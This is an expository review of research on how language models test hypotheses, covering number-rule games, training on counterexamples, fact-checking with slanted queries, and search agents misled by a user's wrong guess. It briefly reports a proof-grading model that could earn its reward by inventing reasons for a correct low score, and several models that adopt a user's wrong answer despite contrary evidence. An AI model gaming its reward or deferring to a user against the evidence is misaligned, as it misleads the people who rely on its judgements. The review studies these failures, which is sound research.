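### Turning the two methods into prompts

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted both methods for their number game. In the two-rule prompt, the model writes a DAX rule and a MED rule before every test, and the program replies "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". The model starts with one DAX triple but no MED triple, so it has no hint like 6-4-2.

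The opposites prompt keeps the ordinary game but tells the model to pick one feature of the example, imagine a triple with the opposite feature, and test it. The prompt's last sentence tells the model to test both triples that confirm its current idea and triples that contradict it. The human training did not include this instruction, which is close to the one that did not help Tweney and colleagues' players. Its effect can't be separated from that of the opposites without a version of the prompt that leaves it out.

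The table averages the models' results, with reasoning models separate from the rest. As before, the ratio compares incompatible tests with compatible ones.

| | Ordinary prompt | Opposites | Two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six runs with reasoning: solved | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Six runs with reasoning: ratio | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Five runs without reasoning: solved | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Five runs without reasoning: ratio | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

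According to the paper's summary, the prompts raised success "from 42% to 56% on average". These figures match the results for the reasoning models alone, averaged over the two prompts. Across all eleven runs, success rose from 32% to 41% with the opposites prompt and to 37% with the two-rules prompt.

For the reasoning models, the improvement came during testing. Their first guess was right about as often with the two-rule prompt (50 of 480 episodes) as without it (51 of 480). After testing, they solved another 224 episodes with the prompt and another 152 without it.

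The models without reasoning also benefited from opposites, which doubled the number of episodes they solved after testing, from 29 to 58 out of 400. When they had to state two rules, that number fell to 18. Their correct first guesses, made before any testing, also fell, from 46 to 33. Without room to reason, these models may have been worse at coming up with a good rule when they had to state two.

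Both prompts also made the reasoning models reason for longer. For the five models with reported figures, the average amount of text per turn rose by 17% with opposites and 38% with two rules. Some of the improvement could come from the extra reasoning. Testing a prompt that asks for equally long reasoning, without mentioning opposites or a second rule, would help measure how much.

### Which rules became easier to find

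Success rates for different kinds of rule show that the two prompts help in different ways. These are averages for the six reasoning models:

| Target rule concerns | Ordinary prompt | Opposites | Two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| order | 31% | 46% | 45% |
| odd and even numbers | 26% | 50% | 38% |
| signs | 14% | 26% | 72% |
| other number properties | 65% | 71% | 57% |

Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that the effects are not concentrated in one kind of rule. This fairly describes the opposites prompt, but most of the benefit of the two-rule prompt comes from rules about signs. These are only three of the 16 target rules, but they account for about 11 of the 15 percentage points that the models gained overall.

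One possible reason is that a model that has seen only negative numbers may not come up with "all negative" as a rule until it has to describe the triples that don't fit. It might then try some positive numbers, just as people in the two-rule game try a descending triple. If so, the prompt helps mainly with rules that involve a contrast the model would otherwise miss, and its average benefit depends on how many of those rules the researchers happened to include.

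### What a higher ratio means with two rules

The two-rule game led to more success in both people and the reasoning models. It also led to fewer negative tests in people and a higher ratio in the models, but both may have been doing the same thing, because tests were counted differently in the two results.

In an example from Jhaveri and colleagues, the model guesses that DAX triples have equal second and third numbers and that MED triples don't. It then tests 2, 4, 6, which is a negative test of the DAX guess but a positive test of the MED guess. Klayman and Ha classify a test by the rule the player is trying out, so the test would be positive if the model was looking for an example of MED. The program presumably compares each triple with the DAX guess, so it would count the same test as incompatible. A rise from 0.30 to 0.65 therefore doesn't show that the models had become more willing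 to challenge their guesses, since they may only have been looking for examples that confirmed a second guess.

The opposites prompt also affected the ratio and success differently. QwQ-32B went from solving 50% of episodes to 59%, while its ratio barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.37. In the short version of the game, where three Qwen3 models received a list of 12 possible rules, the prompt raised the ratios from 0.55–1.00 to 0.92–2.05. Success rose from 69% to 78% for the smallest model, but by only about two percentage points for the largest and not at all for the third. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that this version was too easy for the choice of tests to matter much. Or thinking in opposites may mostly help a model discover rules it hadn't considered, which the list already provided.

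### Training a model on another model's tests

A prompt has to be added every time and has to suit the task. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore tried to train the behaviour into the model, using a teacher and a student. The teacher can be the same model as the student or a larger one.

The teacher first plays 1,600 games with the opposites prompt, making 45 tests in each, which gives 72,000 training examples. Each example contains the game so far and the teacher's next test, including the reasoning that led to it. The researchers then replace the opposites prompt with the ordinary instructions and train the student to reproduce the teacher's turn word for word, so that it learns to test as the teacher did without the special prompt. The training examples include games that the teacher never solved but leave out the turns on which the teacher stated a guess.

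The researchers then gave the students the usual 80 episodes, with rules that were not in the training games:

| Model | Prompt or training | Solved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | ordinary prompt | 21% | 0.15 |
| | opposites prompt | 36% | 0.35 |
| | trained on its own opposites games | 35% | 0.31 |
| | trained on Qwen3-32B's ordinary games | 44% | 0.22 |
| | trained on Qwen3-32B's opposites games | 59% | 0.38 |
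| Qwen3-32B | ordinary prompt | 41% | 0.14 |
| | opposites prompt | 61% | 0.54 |
| | trained on its own opposites games | 64% | 0.33 |

Training each model on its own games made it about as successful as the prompt did, though the improvement for Qwen3-8B was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053).

Qwen3-8B more than doubled its success by learning from the larger model's ordinary games, which contained no special instruction. Its ratio rose only from 0.15 to 0.22, which was not significant, so much of what it learned must have been something other than making negative tests. It probably learned to reason better about which rules were still possible, since every example included the larger model's reasoning. Learning from the opposites games raised its success by another 15 percentage points, which is the better estimate of what opposites contribute. The researchers did not train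 Qwen3-32B on its own ordinary games, so the same comparison can't be made for that model.

The new rules were also fairly similar to the old ones. The training games included "ascending", "all even" and "all end with 6", and the test included "descending", "all odd" and "all end with 1". A student that had learned which features of numbers are worth reversing would do well on this test, even if it had learned nothing general about testing hypotheses.

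### Finding out which objects switch on a machine

The Blicket task is a stronger test of generalization because it doesn't involve numbers. Psychologists designed it to study how children learn about causes. The player gets a machine and four or eight objects, two or three of which are "blickets" that can turn the machine on. Depending on the episode, the machine turns on when all of the blickets are on it, at least one is, or exactly one is. The player puts objects on the machine, sees whether it turns on, and has to name both the blickets and the rule.

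Suppose the machine needs both object 0 and object 1 to turn on, but the model guesses that it needs at least two of objects 0, 2 and 3. The model puts objects 0 and 1 on the machine. This is a negative test, because the machine would stay off if the model's guess were right. The machine turns on, which refutes the guess.

Jhaveri and colleagues ran 192 episodes and found that an adapted opposites prompt raised the reasoning models' success rate by about nine percentage points on average. More than half of that gain came from Qwen3-32B, whose success rate rose from 57% to 86%. The models without reasoning did not improve overall.

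After training on the number game, Qwen3-32B solved 77% of the Blicket episodes without the prompt, and its ratio rose from 0.54 to 0.88. This is good evidence that the larger model learned something that wasn't specific to numbers. Qwen3-8B gained only two percentage points from training on its own number games and six from training on the larger model's, and neither gain was significant. With the opposites prompt as well, the trained Qwen3-32B scored 85%, about the same as the untrained model with that prompt. Training seems to provide part of the prompt's benefit, but no further benefit when the prompt is also used.

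### Trying a mathematics problem again

In the last experiment, the researchers looked for an effect on mathematics, using AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, and BeyondAIME, a harder set. When a model got a problem wrong, they told it so and asked it to review its work and try again, up to five times. None of the prompts mentioned opposites.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained on the number game | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B, trained on the number game |
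|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 33% | 60% | 73% | 80% |
| BeyondAIME | 30% | 40% | 52% | 54% |

Both improvements were significant for Qwen3-8B, and neither was for Qwen3-32B. The AIME p-value of 0.039 is based on just twelve problems: ten that only the trained model solved and two that only the original solved.

This experiment probably doesn't measure how models choose tests. The program checks the model's answer and returns the result, so the model doesn't have to find out whether the answer is wrong. A retry measures how well the model revises an answer after the program has marked it wrong, which Wason's students also tended to do well.

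The scoring also rewards variety. A problem counts as solved if any of the six attempts is right, so a model that tries a different approach each time will do better than one that repeats itself, even if it is no better at spotting mistakes. Training on opposites may well encourage this variety. It would help to compare the retries with six fresh attempts by the same model. To study test selection, the researchers could leave out the word "incorrect" and record whether the model tries to check its answer, for example by substituting it into the original equation.

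The training did little harm to the models' performance on ordinary mathematics. After training, Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 92% to 90%, and Qwen3-32B's stayed at 93%.

### Training models to find counterexamples

Other researchers reward a model directly for producing a case that refutes a claim. This is easiest when a computer can check the result, as with programs and formal proofs.

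In *ATGen*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find errors in programs. The model reads a programming problem and a faulty solution, then writes an input and the output that a correct program should give. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but it starts its running maximum at 0. The list 3, 5 won't reveal the mistake, but the list −2, −7 will, because the program returns 0 instead of −2.

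The model earns a reward for stating the right output and, only if it does so, a second reward if the faulty program fails the test. To keep the task difficult, another model writes new solutions to the problem, and the researchers select faulty ones that pass the current test. On 911 faulty programs, 37% of the trained model's tests exposed the error and stated the right output, compared with 16% for an earlier system trained on a fixed set of examples.

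The hypothesis is that the program is correct, meaning that it gives the right output for every input. By Klayman and Ha's definition, (−2, −7) and (3, 5) are therefore both positive tests. The model learned to choose positive tests that were more likely to fail, an improvement that a ratio of negative to positive tests would not show.

*Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) creates mathematical training problems by removing a condition from a proven theorem. For example, removing "greater than 2" from "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" makes the claim false, because 2 is a counterexample. The model has to find the counterexample and prove that it works in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

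Most early attempts at hard problems fail, which leaves the model with little to learn from. The researchers therefore also give partial credit for proving that a candidate violates the missing condition, which every counterexample must do. In the example, this directs the model towards numbers no greater than 2. They generated about 575,000 candidate problems this way. On three sets of test problems, the trained model's first-try success rate was 47% to 74% higher, in relative terms, than the best existing model's.

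Removing a condition doesn't always make a theorem false, so some of these problems have no counterexample. If the model offers a false one, its proof will fail. But the model is always told to find a counterexample and never has to decide whether one exists, so the training doesn't teach it when to stop looking and accept the claim.

Fact-checking has no equivalent of Lean. *ToE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a search agent that chooses among eight actions, including searching for counter-evidence. Before each choice, the agent receives a count of the supporting and opposing passages it has found so far, and it can make up to five searches per claim. The agent can therefore learn when to look for counter-evidence, whereas a fixed instruction would apply to every claim. Running the same agent without the counter-evidence action would show how much it contributes.

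### When a model objects to correct answers

A model that looks harder for mistakes may also find mistakes that aren't there. The number game can't detect this, because a model keeps its credit for a correct guess even if it later rejects that guess. The mathematics experiment can't detect it either, because the model retried only after a wrong answer.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes how training can cause the problem. It trained a model to grade proofs, with a reward for matching a human expert's score. The model could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right low score and inventing the reasons for it. To fix this, the paper trained a second model to check whether the reported errors existed and justified the score, and included its judgement in the reward. *ATGen* avoids the problem more simply, because a test that states the right output can't fail a correct program,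 as long as only one output is right. But every program in its test set was faulty, so the 37% doesn't show how often the model would report a fault in a correct one.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic verifiers, reports that one strict scoring model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. A more lenient language model accepted 34% of wrong answers and rejected 16% of correct ones. The two were tested on different material, so the comparison is only illustrative. If each judged 100 answers, 70 of them correct, the strict model would reject 29 wrong answers and 27 correct ones, so almost half of its rejections would be mistaken. It would judge 72 answers correctly, and the lenient model 79. If only 30 answers were correct, the strict model would do better, judging 87 correctly to the lenient model's 72.

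## What one-sided evidence does to a fact-check

Every test in the rule games gets a "yes" or a "no", while a fact-checker's query returns documents. Two queries can return different documents and still lead to the same verdict, so the effect of a one-sided query depends on how much it changes the documents and how much those documents change the verdict.

### How HerO checks a claim

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *HerO at AVeriTeC*, describe a fact-checker that uses only open-weight language models. It came second in a 2024 competition on AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. Each claim comes with a collection of web documents to search. The possible verdicts are "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence". HerO handles a claim in five steps:

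1. A language model writes eight passages from imagined fact-checking articles about the claim.
2. A keyword search, with the claim and the passages as its query, picks 10,000 sentences from the documents.
3. Another model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. HerO averages the vectors of the claim and the eight passages, and keeps the ten sentences closest to that average.
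4. A language model writes a question that each sentence could answer.
5. A model trained on labelled claims reads the ten questions and answers, writes a justification and gives a verdict.

The imagined passages serve only as a search query, on the theory that a paragraph from a fact-checking article resembles the evidence more than a bare claim does. They don't have to be true, because the model that gives the verdict never sees them. They improve the search only slightly. The retrieved sentences scored 0.28 out of 1 for similarity to the evidence human annotators had collected when the search was done with the passages, and 0.26 with the claim alone.

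The passages also carry the model's own beliefs into the search. In *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences in such passages that follow from the annotated evidence. These would suggest that the model already knew the answer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, wrote at least one such sentence for 54% of AVeriTeC claims. On average, the passages consistently improved results only for claims where they contained such a sentence. The comparison figures without passages cover all claims together, so part of this improvement may be due to well-known claims being easier to check.

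### Making the query take a side

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, ran HerO on 500 AVeriTeC claims with Llama 3.1 8B in every role and changed the prompt for writing the imagined passages. HerO's original prompt lets the model support the claim, refute it, or report missing or conflicting evidence. Bakke and Heggelund instead instructed the model to write only supporting passages, only refuting passages, or balanced ones. Supporting passages work as positive tests of the claim, and refuting passages as negative tests.

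One claim was that Sean Connery wrote a letter to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. The supporting passage cited a biography that supposedly revealed that Apple had approached the actor. The refuting passage called the story a popular myth.

Bakke and Heggelund compared the retrieved documents using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of documents in both sets by the number in either. Supporting and refuting passages had a similarity of 0.42. If the sets were the same size, about six in ten of the documents in each were also in the other. Refuting and balanced passages had a similarity of 0.56, or about seven in ten by the same calculation.

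The verdicts changed much less. The score in the last column is the share of claims for which the system gave the right verdict and found evidence close enough to the annotators'.

| Imagined passages | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting evidence | AVeriTeC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HerO's own prompt | 142 | 334 | 12 | 12 | 0.518 |
| supporting | 162 | 314 | 12 | 12 | 0.480 |
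| refuting | 142 | 330 | 12 | 16 | 0.490 |
| balanced | 141 | 334 | 16 | 9 | 0.522 |

The largest shift was 20 claims, or 4 percentage points, when the passages supported the claim.

Bakke and Heggelund imposed the slant themselves, so their experiment shows what one-sided queries do to this fact-checker, but not whether a model would write such queries on its own. They could have tested that by counting how many passages took each side under HerO's own prompt.

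Some of the difference between the sets of documents is also due to chance. HerO samples its passages with some randomness, so the same prompt would retrieve somewhat different documents on a second run. Bakke and Heggelund don't report the overlap between two such runs, but it is unlikely to be below 0.56, the overlap between two different prompts. The slant therefore probably accounts for at least some of the drop to 0.42.

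### Why balanced passages retrieved much the same documents as refuting ones

Llama often refused to argue for a claim. When Bakke and Heggelund asked it to support "5G causes COVID-19", it replied that it couldn't assist. It refused to write at least one of the eight supporting passages for 94 claims (18.8%), compared with two claims for refuting passages and two for balanced ones. Bakke and Heggelund suggest that these refusals explain why the supporting passages retrieved such different documents.

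The refusals can't be the whole explanation. Even if supporting and refuting passages had retrieved nothing in common for those 94 claims, and their results had overlapped by 0.56 for the other 406, the average would have been 0.45, which is above the observed 0.42. The model refused only 214 of the 4,000 supporting passages, so the affected claims usually had five or six passages left to search with.

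The style of the passages is a more likely cause. Bakke and Heggelund print three passages of each kind for a claim about a US congressman and fraud at a hospice company. All three refuting passages open with "Fact-Checking the Claim", and two of the three balanced passages open almost the same way. Two of the three supporting passages read like news reports, and each names a different company. HerO keeps the sentences closest in meaning to the passages, so both refuting and balanced passages would make it more likely to keep sentences from published fact-checks.

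A balanced passage may also lean towards refuting because the claim is false. HerO classified two thirds of the claims as false, and an accurate article about a false claim consists mostly of evidence against it. Comparing the overlaps separately for true and false claims would help distinguish this explanation from style. If style is the main cause, balanced passages should retrieve much the same documents as refuting ones even when the claim is true.

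### Why the verdicts barely moved

Verdicts on individual claims may have changed in ways that cancel out in the totals. For the hospice claim, which was false, the system answered "conflicting evidence" with supporting passages, "refuted" with refuting or balanced ones, and "not enough evidence" with HerO's own prompt. Bakke and Heggelund chose this example because the verdicts differed, so it doesn't show how common such changes are. The scores suggest that these changes weren't rare. About 14 fewer claims earned credit with refuting passages than with HerO's own prompt, although no verdict total changed by more than four. The average quality of the evidence was the same in both conditions, so at least some verdicts had probably changed.

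Some of those changes may not come from the slant. In the hospice example, balanced passages and HerO's own prompt retrieved the same top four sentences in the same order, yet the system reached different verdicts.

The large share of "refuted" verdicts also limited how much the totals could change. HerO's own prompt already produced 334 of them, so refuting passages could add to that number only by changing the other 166. If the verdict model answers "refuted" whenever it sees no clear support, it will give the same verdict on many different sets of documents. Supporting passages could have changed any of the 334 "refuted" verdicts, yet they reduced that total by only 6%. An equal number of true and false claims would make for a fairer test of both kinds of passage.

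The verdict may instead have come from the model's memory, with the documents hardly mattering. Bakke and Heggelund asked Llama to judge the claims without documents, and it answered "not enough evidence" for 235 of the 500. It refuted 133, and the full system refuted 81% of those, compared with 67% of all claims. Knowing the model's answer from memory therefore helps only a little in predicting the system's verdict. This is weak evidence against the memory explanation, because the two versions used different prompts.

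A verifier with stable accuracy could still be answering from memory. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) measured how much a verifier's answers depend on the evidence it receives. On FEVER, a dataset of claims based on Wikipedia, this score fell from 99 to 11 when training left out examples whose evidence had been removed, while accuracy stayed relatively stable.

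The simplest explanation is that both queries often found the same document containing the decisive sentence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this from a different system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*. They traced the annotated evidence for 293 claims from the search to the verdict. In small collections where the evidence was easy to find, a single search returned all of it for 226 of the 228 claims with annotated evidence. More elaborate search methods used two to nine times as many model calls without consistently improving accuracy.

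Most of the remaining errors in that condition came after the search. For example, different documents would not have fixed the error on the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The system found a sentence that contradicted the claim, and the judging model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic check then found no passage supporting that verdict and changed it to "not enough information".

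Finding the evidence still matters. When the same system had to search the full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. So a fact-checker can be insensitive to most changes in its documents and still do badly when the search becomes harder.

Shared documents and the lean towards "refuted" seem the most likely reasons for HerO's stable verdicts, but the experiment can't separate their effects. Bakke and Heggelund counted how many documents differed between the sets, but not how many supported or opposed the claim. Two sets with few documents in common can still have the same balance of evidence.

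### Comparing what an agent reads with what it could have read

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measure that balance directly in research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a report. Each document gets a score between −1 and 1, depending on which side it supports and how strongly. They compare the average score of the documents an agent opened with the average for all available documents.

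Suppose a pool has five documents for a claim (+1 each) and five against it (−1 each), so its average is 0. An agent that opens three supporting documents and one opposing document has an average of

(3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5

The gap of 0.5 might come from the agent's preference for supporting documents, or from when it stopped searching. Suppose another agent picks documents at random from a large, evenly split pool. It stops if the first document supports the claim, and otherwise opens one more. Its average is 1 half the time, 0 a quarter of the time, and −1 a quarter of the time. Over many searches, the mean of these averages is 0.25, even though the agent chose its documents at random.

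To separate the effects of selection and stopping, Xiao and colleagues ran every search in four versions. Either the agent or a random draw chose the documents, and the search either continued for ten rounds or ended when the agent decided. With invented figures, the average scores of the opened documents might be:

| | Always ten rounds | Agent decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of documents | 0.0 | 0.1 |
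| Agent chooses documents | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Here the effect of selection is 0.3 and the effect of stopping is 0.1. The remaining 0.1 of the total arises only when the agent controls both selection and stopping.

The real experiment used 200 medical questions, two open-weight models and three repeats of each version, for a total of 4,800 searches. Agents that could decide when to stop did so after about five rounds. Xiao and colleagues report how consistently the effects repeated, on a scale where values near 0 mean no consistent differences between questions and 1 means perfect agreement between repeats. The effect of selection scored about 0.68 for both models, and the effect of stopping scored about 0.10. If an agent's choices moved the evidence in one direction on a question, they tended to do so again on the next attempt. The effect of stopping was much less predictable.

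Early stopping could have a large effect and still score near 0 if it moved the average by the same amount on every question, because the measure depends on differences between questions. Xiao and colleagues don't report the average size or direction of either effect. The agents also had no claim to confirm. In the medical questions, a positive score means that a treatment increased some outcome and a negative score means that the treatment decreased it, so a consistent tilt could reflect which studies best matched the agents' queries.

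Another experiment shows that early evidence can change the rest of a search. Open Deep Research, a publicly available agent, investigated 36 disputed claims in paired runs, one with search results arranged to favour supporting documents and the other with results arranged to favour opposing ones. Both runs began with the same query and used the same random draws. By the fourth round, the queries differed in 64% of the pairs, and the sequences of opened documents differed in 75%. The researchers imposed the slant, as in Bakke and Heggelund's study.

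After two documents, the average score differed by 0.58 between the two arrangements. It also differed from the whole pool's average by 0.57, but two documents drawn at random from an evenly split pool would be off by 0.5 on average because the sample is so small.

Longer searches reduced the error but did not remove the effect of slanted results. In a separate test with slanted rankings, the average error fell from 0.84 after one round to 0.50 after four and 0.41 after ten. Random draws from an evenly split pool would miss by about 0.38 after four documents and 0.25 after ten. The comparison is rough because the real pools weren't all evenly split and some searches stopped early.

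Xiao and colleagues also developed a correction that estimates the average for the whole pool from what the agent read. It predicts the score of every document and adjusts the total, using the agent's probability of choosing each document it opened. For Open Deep Research, this reduced the error after two documents from 0.57 to 0.23. The predictions alone, without anything the agent had read, reduced it to 0.24. The method requires a list of all available documents, which a fact-checker on the open web doesn't have.

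The corrected estimate can't show how slanted a search was, because a good correction gives the same answer however the agent searched. Xiao and colleagues therefore needed the experiment with four versions.

They score the documents behind a report rather than its verdict, while Bakke and Heggelund recorded verdicts but didn't score the documents. Scoring HerO's documents in the same way would show whether supporting passages retrieved more supporting evidence. If they did, the verdict model performed well despite slanted evidence. If they didn't, the evidence had little slant, so the experiment did little to test how the model handles it.

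### Systems that search for counter-evidence

Some newer fact-checkers include instructions to look for evidence against the claim. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) turned the public guidelines of the news agency AFP into ten instruction files that a search agent can load as needed. One file requires a search for counter-evidence and a self-check before the verdict. On 491 AVeriTeC claims, the files raised accuracy from 70.8% to 74.8% with GPT-4o and from 69.4% to 74.2% with GPT-4o-mini.

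Giving the agent the files only while it gathered evidence accounted for three percentage points of the gain with either model. But the agent decides which files to load, and files other than the counter-evidence one cover how to word queries and judge sources. Chen and colleagues did not test the system with only the counter-evidence file removed. They also describe a mistake that the guidance caused. The claim was that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas, and the original system accepted an estimate of 53–54% as close enough. With the files, the agent required an exact figure for 2020, didn't find one and wrongly answered that there wasn't enough evidence.

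In *Towards Robust Fact-Checking*, Trinh, Nguyen and Hy (2025) have a model write several queries from different angles to find both supporting and refuting material. On claims that require facts from two Wikipedia articles, their accuracy measure, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 with one query to 0.60 with three, then fell to 0.54 with five. They varied the number of queries but not whether the queries were meant to find supporting or refuting material, so the gain might come from searching more.

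A verifier can also look for counter-evidence in the passages it already has. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave one model the role of Advocate and another the role of Challenger, which looked for counter-evidence and missing qualifications in a fixed set of passages. A third model checked what the quotations from both sides established, without knowing which side had offered each one. A program then derived a verdict or abstained.

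A single judge was right on 186 of 300 claims. Replacing its verdict whenever the procedure with opposing roles reached one raised the total to 195. Asking the same judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict gave 196 with similar computation, so the opposing roles did no better than repetition. Across the judges in the study, replacing verdicts with the procedure's also overturned 4% to 5% of the correct ones. None of these comparisons removes only the Challenger, so they don't isolate its effect.

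Huang and Deng's *CounterRefine* (2026), a study of question answering, comes closest to measuring a counter-evidence search on its own. A model drafts an answer, searches again with the draft in the query, and then keeps or revises it. Asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, the model first answered Collin Roesler. Searching with that name was a positive test of the guess, but it refuted the guess by finding a list of winners with Annick Bricaud as the 2018 recipient.

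On 4,326 short factual questions, the method raised the share of correct answers from 63.7% to 67.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 67.3% to 73.1% with GPT-5. With Claude, it corrected 180 wrong answers and made eight right ones wrong. Huang and Deng also ran a version whose second search used only the original question, to see what the draft answer contributed. On 300 questions from another dataset, HotpotQA, both versions scored 76.0% with Claude and 71.7% with GPT-5.

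This result doesn't show that searching with the draft answer is useless, because the second search had little or nothing new to find, whatever its query. That version of HotpotQA supplies only ten paragraphs per question, and the first search could already keep up to ten. The same comparison on the 4,326 questions for which the system searched the web would be much more informative.

Finding counter-evidence doesn't help if the verifier doesn't use it. Xiao and Yu found that telling search agents to look for disconfirming evidence could make them open more of it without improving their answers.

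A direct test in fact-checking would keep the number of queries fixed, replace one ordinary query with a search for counter-evidence, and count how many more false claims the system caught and how many true claims it wrongly rejected. Bakke and Heggelund's comparison is close to this test, and its refuting passages scored lower than the balanced ones, 0.490 against 0.522. But those passages replaced the whole search, whereas a counter-evidence step normally adds to one. Running HerO with four supporting and four refuting passages for each claim, and keeping the five best sentences from each side, would test this with little extra work.

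## Search agents given a wrong answer before they search

In the fact-checking experiments, researchers usually decided whether the queries were for or against the claim. A search agent writes its own queries, so a guess from the user can affect what it searches for, reads and concludes. Xiao and Yu measured each of these effects separately by giving ten models the same questions with and without a wrong guess from the user.

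### One invented world

The experiment uses 200 small collections of documents, which Xiao and Yu call worlds. In one, about the Tannerholt Meridian Tables, three documents name the right author, Dagny Vantiel, three name Maren Corvane, and the rest are unrelated. The documents for Vantiel are firsthand records from the time of the tables, while those for Corvane are later attributions, so an agent that reads both kinds has a good reason to choose Vantiel.

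The agent has eight tool calls. Each call can either run a keyword search, which returns the titles and a few words of text from up to three documents, or open one document in full. A seed is a guess stated before the search. Each agent searches every world with no seed, a wrong seed, a correct seed and a self-generated seed. The unsure user provides the wrong and correct seeds, and the agent states the self-generated seed in one sentence.

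Given the wrong seed, an agent might search only for Corvane and never see a document that names Vantiel. Another agent might search for the tables without naming an author, get results for both authors, and open only the one for Corvane. A third might open a firsthand record that names Vantiel and still answer "Corvane".

Xiao and Yu can use their logs to tell these failures apart. They call it "surfacing" when a document for the right author appears in the search results.

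Agents often missed the counter-evidence even when they weren't given a guess. The nine models in the final comparison saw a document for the right author in only 75% to 80% of worlds. Five of them saw one in 151 of the 200 worlds, which suggests that they mostly got the same first page of results and seldom looked much further. An agent that sees only Corvane on the first page has no reason to suspect a rival.

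### Where each model went wrong

The table shows how much the wrong seed reduced each measure, in percentage points, compared with no seed. A minus sign means the measure rose. The last column shows how often the agent chose the wrong author in worlds where it opened counter-evidence, first without the seed and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy lost | Drop in surfacing | Drop in opening | Wrong author chosen after opening counter-evidence |
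|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1% → 25% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5% → 18% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0% → 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1% → 1% |
| Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0% → 0% |

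OpenAI's two models, Luna and Sol, failed mainly because they stopped finding the counter-evidence. For Luna, this explains almost all of the loss in accuracy. When given no guess, Luna opened a document for the right author in 151 worlds and chose the wrong author in 19% of them, leaving about 122 right answers. When given the wrong guess, it opened such a document in only 41 worlds and chose wrongly in 12% of them, leaving about 36. If Luna was right only in those worlds, its accuracy fell from about 61% to 18%, which almost exactly matches the reported loss.

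Qwen3-Next usually still found the counter-evidence after being given the wrong guess, but opened it less often. When a document for the right author appeared in its results, it opened one 77% of the time without the guess and 39% with it. It may still have noticed the right author's name and dismissed it without opening the document, since the few words shown in the results can reveal which author a document supports.

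GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 opened counter-evidence about as often as before, but more often accepted the guess after reading it. Nearly a third of Haiku's loss came from answers that did not choose an author. MiniMax M2.5 also accepted the guess more often after reading counter-evidence, and it opened counter-evidence in 7 percentage points fewer worlds. That drop could explain up to a third of its loss, and the rest came after it had opened the evidence.

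The other three models, all from Anthropic, showed no detectable loss of accuracy. The results for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5 ruled out a change of more than five points in either direction. The results for Sonnet 5 ruled out a drop of that size, but its accuracy might have risen by slightly more than five points. All three still made errors, because they too failed to see the right author's documents in about a fifth to a quarter of worlds, whether or not the user had offered a guess.

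Xiao and Yu excluded the tenth model, Anthropic's Fable 5, because many of its responses were empty. It gave a usable answer in 137 worlds when given no guess and in 169 when given the wrong one. The true effect of the wrong guess could be anywhere from a 30-point gain to a 17-point loss, depending on what the missing answers would have been.

Errors in extracting answers can also distort such comparisons. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, describe a test in which a small model appeared to get 154 of 400 questions right without a wrong hint and none right with it. The scoring program had treated citation markers as part of the answer, and the hint affected how often the model added them. Once they deleted the markers, all 800 answers across both conditions were correct.

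### Trust, sycophancy or a repeated name

Luna and Sol may have been looking for support for Corvane, or they may just have copied the name into their queries. The wrong author's name appeared in 14% of Luna's queries with no seed and 79% with the wrong seed. For Sol, the share rose from 15% to 68%. The share of searches whose results favoured the wrong author also rose, from 40% to 84% for Luna and from 38% to 77% for Sol. With a keyword tool, copying the name could be enough to cause this second increase.

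People can also slant their searches without meaning to confirm a belief. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked 713 people to choose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about and write a search query about it. The queries leaned towards what people already believed, but only 8% said they had meant to confirm it. Leaving those people out hardly changed the result.

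Repeating the guess in a query isn't necessarily harmful. Opus 5 also used the wrong author's name more often with the seed, in 29% of queries compared with 16% without it, but it found the counter-evidence just as often. It must have also run other searches or looked at results that covered both authors.

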